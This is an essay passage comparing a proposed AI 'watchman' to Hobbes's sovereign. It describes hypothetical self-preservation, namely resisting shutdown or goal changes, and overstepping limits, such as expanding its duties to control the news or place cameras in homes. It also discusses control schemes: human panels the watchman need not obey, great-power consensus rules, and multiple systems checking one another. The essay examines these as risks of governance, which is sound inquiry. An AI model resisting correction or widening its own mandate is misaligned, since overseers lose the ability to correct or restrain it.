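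Even this narrow job requires great power. The watchman must prevent anyone from building a superintelligence that could defeat it, or at least inspect every such project. It must watch the world closely enough to catch a bioterrorist. It would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its goals, except by a procedure agreed in advance. Under the proposal, it would also prevent extortion between governments, premature claims to other parts of the galaxy, and any other arrangement that would permanently settle humanity's future.

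Hobbes's sovereign also has a job, which is to keep people safe. In chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, he says people trust it with power for that purpose. But he defines safety to include all the contentments of life that people can gain by honest work, and says the sovereign answers only to God for how it does the job. He also held that whoever has the task of keeping the peace may judge what it requires. A watchman that interpreted its own duties could expand them in the same way. It might decide that preventing war required controlling the news, or that preventing bioterrorism required cameras in every home.

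Under the proposal, a panel of people could settle unclear cases, as courts do, or the watchman could work out what such a panel would have decided. A human panel would be a check only if the watchman obeyed it, and nobody could force it to. Nixon obeyed the Supreme Court because he needed other people's cooperation, which the watchman would not need. If the watchman instead works out the panel's decision itself, it is judging its own case.

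Alignment would have to keep the watchman within its limits, as force and mutual need do for officials in a constitutional state. A well-designed watchman might keep to its duties willingly, and more reliably than any human official. Hobbes rejected limits on the sovereign partly because he thought that people keep their promises only out of fear or pride, but an AI might be trustworthy without either motive. Its builders would have to get its goals right before they turned it on, though, since they could correct a mistake afterward only if the watchman let them.

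Changing the watchman's duties also has to be neither too hard nor too easy. The proposal would require a consensus of the major powers. If there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a correction that the watchman needs, all five will agree only 33% of the time. A simple majority rule would pass the correction 94% of the time, but it would also let three governments turn the watchman against the other two.

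Several systems could check one another instead. One could decide what to do, another could verify that the decision was within the watchman's duties, and a third could carry it out. If each has an independent 5% chance of being seriously misaligned, there is about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are. If they share a design flaw, that chance could be as high as 5%. Alternatively, the United States and China, not trusting each other's systems, could each build a watchman to oversee the other country and its allies. That would make a shared flaw less likely, but the two watchmen would have no common judge if they disagreed about Taiwan.

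One commenter asks why states couldn't make similar commitments now, such as agreeing to jointly punish anyone who starts a war. Powerful states have rarely submitted to impartial human judges, and it is unclear why they would trust an artificial one more. Another commenter points out that war is currently the last resort when negotiations fail. If the watchman bans war, countries need to know what will happen when they can't agree, and a state that expects to do badly under the new rules may refuse to let anyone build the watchman.

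The proposal also describes a watchman that uses only diplomacy, in case countries refuse to give it the means to stop an invasion. People could shut this version down if it exceeded its mandate, but a government determined to invade its neighbor could ignore it.
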